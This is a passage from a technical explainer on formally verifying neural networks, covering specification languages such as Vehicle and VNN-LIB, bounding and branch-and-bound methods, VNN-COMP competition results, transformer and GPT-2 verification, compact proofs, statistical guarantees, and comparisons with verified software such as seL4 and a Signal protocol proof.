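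An auditor should therefore record the versions of both ONNX and VNN-LIB with each result. Roy and colleagues say people sometimes forget to do this. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

### Vehicle

VNN-LIB queries are also hard for people to read. They get longer as the number of inputs grows, and Cordeiro and colleagues give an example for a small image that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB 1.0. The numbers can be hard to interpret too, because developers often *normalise* a network's inputs (rescale them to a range such as 0 to 1). A query then uses the rescaled values instead of the original units, such as metres.

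Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, present a language that lets engineers write properties in real-world units. The robot's property would look like this:

```
type Input  = Tensor Rat [1]
type Output = Tensor Rat [1]

distance = 0
speed = 0

@network
f : Input -> Output

near : Input -> Bool
near x = 0.0 <= x ! distance <= 2.1

@property
slowNearPeople : Bool
slowNearPeople = forall x . near x => f x ! speed <= 1.45
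```

A *tensor* is an array of numbers, and `x ! distance` picks out the number at position 0. The last line is almost the contract itself. To turn it into a query, the compiler must:

1. Negate the property. "For every x, if x is near then f(x) ≤ 1.45" becomes "find an x that is near and has f(x) > 1.45".
2. Replace f(x) with two new variables, X for the network's input and Y for its output, and record that X = x.
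3. Eliminate x, which VNN-LIB doesn't know about, by rewriting every condition on x as a condition on X.
4. Write out the result, which is the query given earlier.

Step 3 is trivial here because the robot's network takes metres directly. Suppose the developer had trained it on distances divided by 5. The engineer would add that division to the specification and leave the 2.1 m limit unchanged. The compiler would record X = x/5, solve for x = 5X, and turn 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.1 into 0 ≤ X ≤ 0.42. If the verifier then found a counterexample at X = 0.3, Vehicle would report it as 1.5 m. An engineer who wrote the VNN-LIB by hand would have to do both conversions, and a reviewer would have to recognise 0.42 as 2.1 m.

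If a network's two inputs are a + b and a − b, the compiler has to solve simultaneous equations to recover a and b. The number of steps in the standard method grows with the cube of the number of inputs, and even a small 28 × 28 image has 784 inputs. In *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey avoid most of this work by first trying to substitute whole arrays at once. Their compiler turned ten properties of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, into 42 queries in under half a second.

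The compiler rejects specifications that nest "there is" inside "for every", or the reverse, because verifiers can't check them. An example is a rule that for every rejected loan applicant, there is a realistic change that would lead to acceptance. The compiler must also be able to invert any calculation the engineer applies to the inputs.

### From a network property to a system property

Vehicle can pass a verified property on to Agda, so that an engineer can use it in a proof about a whole system. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a car on a road 6 units wide. A side wind can change by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor can be wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, both measured from the centre of the road, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways speed. Its property is:

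if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x − y| < 1.25

The expression c + 2x − y predicts the car's next position. Without steering or a change in the wind, the car would move as far sideways as it did in the last step, from x to x + (x − y) = 2x − y. Steering adds c. Sensor errors can shift the prediction by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind can shift the car by at most 1. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 from the centre, so the car stays on the road. Agda checks the proof that this holds at every step, and the verifier Marabou proves the network's property.

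In an earlier version of the example, *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) used a network with over 20,000 units, far more than earlier proofs of this kind in a proof assistant had handled. Vehicle gives Agda the property as a statement about an unspecified function, without the network's weights. It stores Marabou's result with a digital fingerprint of the ONNX file, and the Agda proof fails if the file later changes, as it would if the network were retrained. The proof still relies on Vehicle's record being correct, because the record is not a certificate that Agda can check.

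### Properties that fit a formula

Verifiers can check several kinds of property besides the robot's speed limit. In the formulas below, ‖a − b‖ is the distance between two arrays, and f and g are networks.

| Property | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output bound | for every x, A(x) → f(x) ≤ c | The robot drives slowly near people |
| Local robustness around x̂ | for every x, ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε → ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ | Slight noise in a photo barely changes the scores |
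| Monotonicity | for every x and x′, x ≤ x′ → f(x) ≤ f(x′) | The speed command never falls as the person gets further away |
| Equal treatment | for every x and x′, (xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i except s) → f(x) = f(x′) | A credit score doesn't change if only the applicant's sex does |
| Equivalence | for every x, A(x) → ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε | A compressed network behaves like the original |

Conditions can also compare outputs with each other. The ACAS Xu network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. One property requires that the network never choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The system's designers could write such properties because they understood the task independently of the network.

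Robustness needs no such understanding, which partly explains its popularity. For the robot at x̂ = 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, it requires every command for readings from 0.4 to 0.6 m to be within 0.1 m/s of 0.9 m/s. But a network can be perfectly robust and still wrong, for example if it reports "no pedestrian" for every image. Robustness also covers only the neighbourhoods that someone lists. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that engineers usually list small regions around the training examples, because in most cases nobody can define the set of inputs a network will receive.

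Monotonicity compares two runs of the same network, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express without a merged file. In version 2.0, the robot's query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line specifies that both declarations refer to the same ONNX file, so the verifier can apply what it derives about one copy to the other. A solution would be a pair of readings for which the robot drives faster when the person is nearer.

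Equal treatment uses the same construction, with every input equal except the protected attribute s. A counterexample is easy for a court or an applicant to understand, because it is two people who differ only in that attribute and receive different scores. A proof is less informative, because the property holds automatically if the lender removes sex from the inputs, even though the scores may still depend on sex indirectly through occupation or shopping habits. Fairness rules that compare approval rates between groups don't fit this form, because those rates depend on who applies.

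Categories cause a further difficulty. If the lender records sex as 0 or 1, a verifier that searches the whole range from 0 to 1 may report a counterexample at 0.5, which matches nobody in the lender's data. The engineer can restrict the value to 0 or 1, but Cordeiro and colleagues warn that each added alternative greatly increases the computation needed for verification. A search over all combinations of values may also find impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, unless conditions exclude them.

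### When nobody can write the specification

All these formulas use quantities with a settled meaning, such as a distance or an income. A camera image also consists of numbers, but nobody knows a formula over pixels that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. Similarly, no known formula over tokens defines harmful advice.

Conventional software usually has a specification that is independent of its code. For example, a sorting program must return the same items in ascending order, whichever algorithm it uses. Developers often train a neural network because they can't write such a specification and have only examples of correct answers. Daggitt and colleagues observed in 2022 that networks are typically used in areas where a formal specification "remains elusive". In a later paper, they acknowledged that this makes Vehicle hard to apply to vision and language.

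This difficulty would arise for the robot if its operator replaced the distance sensor with a camera and a second network, h, that estimates distance from an image. The sensor's contract guarantees a reading within 0.1 m of the true distance d. But d is neither an input nor an output of h, so a query limited to those values can't include it. There are several ways to bring d back into the formula, but each has a drawback.

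The developer could use a simulator, a program R that draws an image from d and from other settings w, such as lighting and clothing. The specification becomes:

for every d from 0 to 5 and every permitted w, |h(R(d, w)) − d| ≤ 0.1

"Person" now means a figure that the simulator draws, and people can at least inspect that definition. However, graphics software contains many operations that network verifiers don't support. The developer has to either simplify R or test a sample of settings, and testing a sample doesn't prove the property. The result also doesn't cover anything the simulator can't draw, such as a child crouching behind a crate if nobody modelled crates.

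A generative model can replace the simulator. It is a network, G, trained on real photographs to produce an image from d and random numbers z. Because G is a network, a verifier can in principle analyse h(G(d, z)) as a single larger network, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can declare both and require G's output to equal h's input. The images may look more realistic than a simulator's, but G has no specification either, so using it moves the unspecified behaviour from h into the trusted base. A proof about h(G(d, z)) can succeed even if G draws a person 2.5 m away when d is 1.5 m, or never draws wheelchair users.

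A specification can also use concepts that people have names for, such as "upright figure". The developer trains a small function to score each concept from the values in one of the network's hidden layers. A rule might then require the network to report a person whenever the score for "upright figure" exceeds 0.8. Such a rule is easy to discuss with a safety engineer, but a proof covers only the score, so tests have to establish whether the score tracks upright figures. TRAC's verdicts similarly depend on the accuracy of its labels. Someone lying on the pavement may score low on every concept, and the rule would then not require the network to report a person.

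For a chatbot, the corresponding approach would be to train a classifier that scores answers for harm and require a low score for every prompt. The classifier's mistakes then become part of the specification, and an attacker can search for them. The number of prompts is also an obstacle, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. A verifier can group prompts by treating the numbers that represent tokens as continuous, but the group then includes values that correspond to no token. A proof over such a group would still be valid, but a counterexample might not correspond to any real prompt.

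The simulator is the easiest of these substitutes to audit, because people wrote its definition of a person and can correct it. But none of the substitutes can establish the camera's 0.1 m guarantee for real streets. The operator therefore keeps the distance sensor, supports its guarantee with measurements, and seeks a proof only for f.

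## Proving a property of a neural network

The robot's contract requires f(x) ≤ 1.45 for every reading x from 0 to 2.1. Verification methods analyze whole ranges of readings at once and differ mainly in how much detail they keep about each range. Methods that keep less detail run faster but may fail to determine whether the property holds.

The network computes f(x) = 0.4 + r(x) − r(x − 1) + 0.6·r(x − 2.5), where r turns negative numbers into 0.

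### Interval bounds

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, works out the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could have:

1. The reading x is between 0 and 2.1, so r(x) is too.
2. The value x − 1 is between −1 and 1.1, so r(x − 1) is between 0 and 1.1.
3. The value x − 2.5 is always negative, so r(x − 2.5) is 0.
4. The command is therefore at least 0.4 + 0 − 1.1 = −0.7 and at most 0.4 + 2.1 − 0 = 2.5.

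These bounds are correct but inconclusive, because 1.45 lies between them. A command of 2.5 would need r(x) = 2.1 and r(x − 1) = 0 at the same time, so the reading x would have to be both 2.1 and at most 1. The method allows this impossible combination because it doesn't account for both units receiving the same x.

Cutting the range into pieces reduces the error. For readings above 1, a piece of width w gives an upper bound of 1.4 + w, so pieces 0.05 m wide are narrow enough. The verifier needs 22 of them, plus one for all readings below 1. That is easy with one input, but ten inputs cut into 22 pieces each would give about 27 trillion combinations.

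### Exact solving

A unit r(z) is *active* when z is positive and *inactive* otherwise. Once a verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network becomes a simple linear formula. For readings from 0 to 2.1, only r(x − 1) changes state, so there are two cases:

- If x is at most 1, then r(x − 1) = 0 and f(x) = 0.4 + x, which is between 0.4 and 1.4.
- If x is at least 1, then f(x) = 0.4 + x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1.4.

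The command never exceeds 1.4 m/s, so the network satisfies its contract.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, automates this kind of reasoning. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex first looks for values that satisfy the linear parts of the network, then repairs any unit whose output doesn't match its input. It splits a unit into two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

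*Mixed-integer programming* does the same job with general-purpose optimisation software. It represents each unit's state by a variable b that must be 0 or 1. With y standing for r(x − 1), the constraints are:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x − 1, y ≤ 1.1b, y ≤ x − b

The constraints force y to equal 0 if b = 0 and x − 1 if b = 1. The software then finds that the largest value of 0.4 + x − y is 1.4.

Both methods are *complete*, meaning they prove every true property given enough time and memory. Completeness is separate from soundness, and an exact method can still be implemented with errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity warn in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that these methods rely on sophisticated solvers, whose heuristics may break soundness.

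### Why the exact problem is hard

A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in ACAS Xu have only 300 units each, but that allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Most combinations can't occur, and a good solver rules out many at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth for every network.

Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample for a network of this kind is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution quickly, and it is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for any NP-complete problem.

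The proof turns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a neural network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". If 1 means true and 0 means false, this clause fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The unit r(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in every other, so the sum of one such unit per clause is the number of failed clauses.

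The inputs could also be fractions, which have no meaning in the puzzle. For an input x between 0 and 1, the expression r(x) − r(2x − 1) detects fractions because it is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. A verifier has solved the puzzle if it can tell whether some input gives 0 for both the failed clauses and the fractions. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, uses 100 networks built on this principle to test verifiers, since the puzzles' answers are known in advance.

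NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances of a problem. A particular network may still be easy to verify. The robot's network, for example, needs only two cases. NP-completeness also doesn't rule out fast methods that sometimes return "unknown".

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One benchmark in the competition, ReluSplitter, makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by replacing units that stay in one state with units that can change state. A developer can also train a network to be easier to verify. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) supports this approach with theoretical results that a suitable network exists even for interval bounds, although the known construction probably needs a network of exponential size.

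### Linear bounds

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, avoids case splits by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. If a unit's input z is between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

λz ≤ r(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where λ is any number from 0 to 1. Because the bounds are formulas in z rather than fixed numbers, CROWN can trace them back through the layers and express the output's bounds in terms of the original inputs. It therefore keeps track of the shared x that interval bounds lose.

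For the robot, r(x − 1) is at least λ(x − 1). The network subtracts this unit, so its lower line gives an upper bound on the command:

f(x) ≤ 0.4 + x − λ(x − 1)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 2.1, where it equals 2.5 − 1.1λ. With λ = 0, the bound is 2.5, no better than before. A slope of λ = 1 cancels the x terms and lowers the bound to 1.4 for every reading, which proves the contract without splitting.

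A later version, α-CROWN, finds good slopes by gradient ascent, which adjusts them in small steps to improve the bound. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a bad choice can only make the result less precise.

CROWN's advantage over interval bounds grows with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with interval bounds in networks that recognise handwritten digits. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 with four layers of 256 units and by up to 792 with six layers. The looser bounds were still sound but far too wide to be useful.

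### Branch and bound

Linear bounds alone can also fail. Suppose the developer retrains the robot and gets a different network:

g(x) = 0.9 + r(x − 1) − 2·r(x − 1.5)

The network's highest command is 1.4 m/s, at a reading of 1.5 m, so the network satisfies the contract. But even with the best slope, the upper bound over the whole range is about 1.69 m/s, which is too high to prove compliance.

*Branch and bound* combines linear bounds with case splitting:

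1. Compute linear bounds for the whole range. Stop if they prove the property.
2. Otherwise, choose a unit that can change state, and make one branch in which it is active and one in which it is inactive.
3. Compute new bounds for each branch, and discard any branch in which they prove the property.
4. Keep splitting the remaining branches until none is left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

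The verifier can prove the contract for g by splitting only r(x − 1), which changes state at x = 1. Below 1, both units are inactive and the command is 0.9. Above 1, r(x − 1) equals x − 1, and bounding r(x − 1.5) with a line of slope ½ gives g(x) ≤ 0.9 + (x − 1) − (x − 1.5) = 1.4. Both branches therefore satisfy the contract.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adds the conditions of each split directly to the bound calculation, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of branches at once. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, records combinations of unit states that led to a contradiction and skips later branches that contain them.

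Memory limits the size of the network and the number of branches. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 GB. They divided the weights of wide networks between two GPUs, which reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. But during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights helped less.

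### What current verifiers can solve

The VNN-COMP competition measures progress in neural network verification by running tools on shared problems with equal-cost hardware. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a ranking of seven tools on 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and an extended track had six more benchmarks.

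| Tool in 2026 | Place | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The winner solved 94% of the main track. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never branches. It solved 46%, mostly by finding counterexamples. Its much lower number of proofs suggests that branching matters most when the property is true, although SuperSimple also ran without a GPU.

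Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It came close to the winner with no recorded errors, so writing a competitive verifier no longer takes years of specialist programming. This faster development also makes independent checks of a verifier's results more important.

A tool earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A false claim of proof therefore earns full points if nobody finds a counterexample.

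SobolBox samples inputs, estimates the range of outputs and reports a property as proved if that range contains no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", yet the table counts 204 of them as proved. The error counts therefore don't measure how often a tool's proofs are wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to supply proofs with such results.

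The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (a network's stored numbers, mostly weights) to 138 million. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier. Its 18 problems covered changes ranging from a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 input values. A network's size is weak evidence of how strong the property is. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by less than a thousandth of a degree. A proof for such a small movement may help compare verifiers, but it wouldn't support a claim that a robot recognises objects as it drives around a room.

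The share of problems solved also depends on which problems the organisers select. For one 2026 benchmark, a researcher ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of image classifiers trained to make their robustness provable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It failed to finish on about 5% of them. In one pair of networks, the failure rate was 6.6% for the normal version and 14.3% for a wider one.

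Training for provable robustness also reduced accuracy. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 of the full brightness range classified 57% of ordinary test images correctly. The verifier proved robustness for only 35% of all test images, even though a change of that size is barely visible.

### Transformers and language models

Language models use an architecture called the *transformer*, which is harder to verify than the networks above. Its *attention* mechanism sets how much each token draws on the others. It multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, then applies *softmax*, a function that turns the results into positive weights adding up to 1. The two straight lines that enclose r don't work for these operations, so researchers have to find new bounds.

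*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses adjustable bounds, much as α-CROWN uses adjustable slopes. It reports proving robustness in many cases where earlier methods couldn't.

The networks in such tests can be very small. The competition's main transformer benchmark has two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The designers reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard operation to make verification easier. The classifiers classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The properties allow each colour value to change by only 1/255 of its range.

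Some verified language systems avoid the problem by keeping the large model outside the proof. The SafeNLP benchmark covers two safety tasks, recognising when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising medical questions that a chatbot might answer harmfully. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. For each sentence, the researchers generate rephrasings and draw a box around the rephrasings' lists of numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

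A proof of this kind could help a chatbot provider show that it meets a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine. But a new rephrasing may fall outside the box, and nothing proves that the language model places similar questions close together. The proof also doesn't cover what the chatbot says after it recognises the question.

The largest attempt in this group, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), studies GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model whose small version has 124 million parameters. It examines whether slight changes to the numbers that represent each token of a prompt can change the model's most likely next token.

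| Comparison | Prompts on which the top token stays the same |
|---|---|
| With the 20 most likely tokens | 45 of 50 |
| With the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens | 20 of 50 |

The changes covered by these figures are only 3% to 7% as large as the smallest change that would turn one token into another, so the region around a prompt contains no other real prompt. The calculation also estimates part of the error by sampling and doubles the estimate for safety, which doesn't give a strict bound. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. The results are therefore strong evidence of local stability, but not proofs.

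Their results for the first layer don't depend on that estimate. Earlier researchers had identified two of GPT-2's attention heads as detectors of repeated words. Using 60 prompts that each contained a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues tested whether each head kept focusing most strongly on the same token under small changes. They proved that one head did so on all 60 prompts, but could prove it for the other on only one. A proof about an internal mechanism can reveal a difference that earlier studies of single inputs missed, but it doesn't establish that the model's answers are right.

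Even GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Leading companies mostly don't publish their models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the small GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues also tried a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. Checking the attention in one of its layers took about 45 minutes per sample and proved stability in 41% of cases, while attacks suggested that up to 91% were stable. More computing power alone is unlikely to close this gap, because the bounds become less precise as models grow.

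### Compact proofs

A proof can also concern a model's average accuracy instead of its behaviour around one input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves that a model is right on at least a given share of all inputs. The researchers first work out how the model reaches its answers, which is called *mechanistic interpretability*, and then use that explanation to shorten the proof.

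Gross and colleagues studied transformers with one layer and about 8,300 parameters. Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They found that the models give a number about 3.4 times more attention for each increase of 1 in its value, and then copy the numbers that receive the most attention. A proof can use this pattern to treat many inputs together.

They tested 102 ways of constructing a proof on 151 trained models. Three of them show the trade-off between length and precision:

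| Method | Calculation steps | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the attention and copying steps separately | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The models' actual accuracy is 99.92% in every row. Checking the parts separately makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

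The guarantee falls because the explanation doesn't account for small, noise-like irregularities in the weights, and a short proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. One of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained errors as the main obstacle, and it would probably be worse in a model with many layers.

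*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proposes a related method that extracts the part of a transformer responsible for one narrow task and uses a solver to check that part's behaviour on a finite set of inputs.

A guaranteed accuracy would be more useful for compliance than robustness around selected examples, because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy figures. But the guarantee holds only for a stated distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues could assume that all combinations of four numbers are equally likely, whereas nobody can write down the exact distribution of loan applications or medical images.

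### Statistical guarantees in place of proof

For networks too large to verify, developers can use statistical methods, which usually require only running the network, so its size matters much less. The simplest method is to test random inputs. If n independent tests find no violation, the probability of a violation is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For the robot, 3,000 random readings without a violation would put that limit at about 0.1%.

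Random tests can easily miss a narrow fault. Suppose the network broke its contract only for readings between 1.3 and 1.3001 m. If every reading from 0 to 2.1 m were equally likely, 3,000 tests would have only about a 13% chance of finding the fault. The 0.1% limit would still be correct, since the fault affects fewer than one reading in 20,000, but an attempt to prove the contract would fail.

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a margin for new cases. It would suit the camera network from the previous section:

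1. The operator collects 999 street images, measures the true distance to the nearest person in each, and records the network's errors.
2. The operator sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 950th. Suppose it is 0.3 m.
3. The error on the next image is then at most 0.3 m with a probability of at least 950/1,000, or 95%.

The result holds regardless of how the network works, but the new image must come from the same source as the old ones. If the operator collects the images in summer, the guarantee doesn't cover snow. The 95% is also an average over all images, so the network could do well on adults and much worse on wheelchair users. Measuring each group separately would reveal that, if there were enough images. Ladner and colleagues describe two verifiers in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, that use conformal prediction to handle larger networks. They note that NNV's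 version provides "only probabilistic guarantees".

*Randomised smoothing* changes the classifier so that a robustness theorem applies to it. The system adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that if noise of standard deviation σ leads to the same answer with probability p, and p is above ½, then the most common answer cannot change within a distance

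R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, for example, R is about 0.32.

The theorem is exact and covers every input within that distance, including those an attacker chooses. But the developer has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the result holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. It also applies only to the majority vote, so a company that runs the original network once per input can't rely on it. Running the network many times for each answer makes the system slower, and the noise can make it less accurate.

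| Method | Claim it supports | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | No input in the stated range violates the property | The model and the verifier are correct |
| Random testing | Violations are probably rare | Future inputs follow the tested distribution |
| Conformal prediction | The next error is within a margin with a stated probability | Future cases come from the same source as past ones |
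| Randomised smoothing | With a stated confidence, the answer is the same for every nearby input | The deployed system takes the majority vote |

A statistical claim suits a duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, because accuracy is itself a rate, but it suits a prohibition less well. As with probabilistic contracts, some violations remain possible, and an attacker can search for them. The robot's operator therefore relies on the two-case proof for f, and would use conformal prediction only for a component such as the camera, where a proof isn't available.

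## How proofs about networks fall short of proofs about software

The two-case proof for f is about exact arithmetic, but the robot runs a program on a chip. Proofs about conventional software can now extend to the machine instructions, but proofs about neural networks usually cover only a mathematical function that the running program approximates.

### What a software proof covers

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof, checked by Isabelle, that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code were correct.

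Other proofs can replace some of these assumptions. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a machine-checked proof that each compiled program behaves as its source code does. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs and found errors in every compiler. CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof didn't cover. This is good evidence that the proof works and that an auditor should look for remaining errors in the trusted base.

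In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a much larger proof about Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. The proof concerns libsignal, the library that handles Signal's encryption, as compiled for a common type of Arm processor. Because it starts from the compiled instructions, it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

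Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the main stages:

1. Agents defined the processor's instructions, its memory and the behaviour of Linux processes in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle.
2. People and agents wrote specifications of what the encryption must achieve.
3. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics.
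4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to connect that mathematics to the compiled instructions.

DeepMind's announcement gives a lower total of "over three million lines". The project took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Human experts reviewed every specification. The agents audited the finished proof and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to check.

Libnanews' *Signal* puts the trusted part, which specifies the protections and describes the machine, at about 26,000 lines, or roughly one for every 250 lines of proof. The proof covers how two people set up a shared secret and how their keys keep changing as they talk. It represents the lowest-level cryptographic routines by contracts that it assumes hold.

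The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is a stronger result than failing to prove it secure, since a prover can also fail on correct code.

The project doesn't cover the whole Signal app. Tom's Hardware notes that the proof probably wouldn't catch code added elsewhere in an app to copy people's messages. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that DeepMind hasn't disclosed the cost, and that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work sped up the analysis. Four weeks is therefore a poor guide to how long the same work would take on software with no earlier verification.

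### Cheaper proofs, and why networks gain less

Other projects also suggest that software proofs now take much less time and money. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved CompCert into Lean in six weeks. The original work took six years, according to Tom's Hardware, but the agents had a finished proof to follow. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the proofs for an implementation of ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, in 15 minutes for $4.14. The price still varies widely, though. On a different task in the same paper, a baseline agent ran for 7.4 hours and cost $1,117.

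The length of a proof matters less than it used to, because a program checks it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that is about 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's checker accepted it. The checker has had bugs, but programmers have written versions in several languages, so a user can check a proof with more than one.

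As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work goes into specifications, which took most of the DeepMind team's effort. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes taking the specification from an existing fuzz harness instead of writing a new one. A fuzz harness is a program that tests a library by feeding it generated inputs. The resulting proofs typically run to 600,000 lines, but they cover only the calls that the harness makes. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software and proved it free of certain kinds of defect. Some errors still got through, including a transposed key derivation, which the proofs could not catch because nobody had turned the published standard into a formal specification.

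Neural networks have gained less, and a missing specification is only part of the reason. People write software with a structure that explains why it works. In a loop that adds up a list, for example, the running total always equals the sum of the items read so far. An agent can guess that statement and a proof checker can confirm it. Such statements are rarely available for the weights of a trained network, so a verifier must instead calculate bounds and split cases, and a language model can help little with that work.

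In practice, software is easier to verify than networks, although in theory it should be harder. No program can decide for every piece of software whether it meets its specification, whereas an exact verifier for a network of the robot's type will always finish, given enough time and memory. But developers can avoid writing software that is hard to verify, and if a proof fails, an agent can change the faulty lines and keep the rest. Repairing a network usually means retraining it, which can change every weight and invalidate the whole proof.

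AI has helped with the conventional software around networks, including the verifier Vibecheck. Agents might also help find the explanations that compact proofs need, but researchers have so far demonstrated those proofs only on very small models.

### Export and preprocessing

A developer typically trains a network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and exports it to the ONNX format for the verifier. The product may run the PyTorch version, the ONNX version or a third version built for its chip. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) explains how these versions can come to differ.

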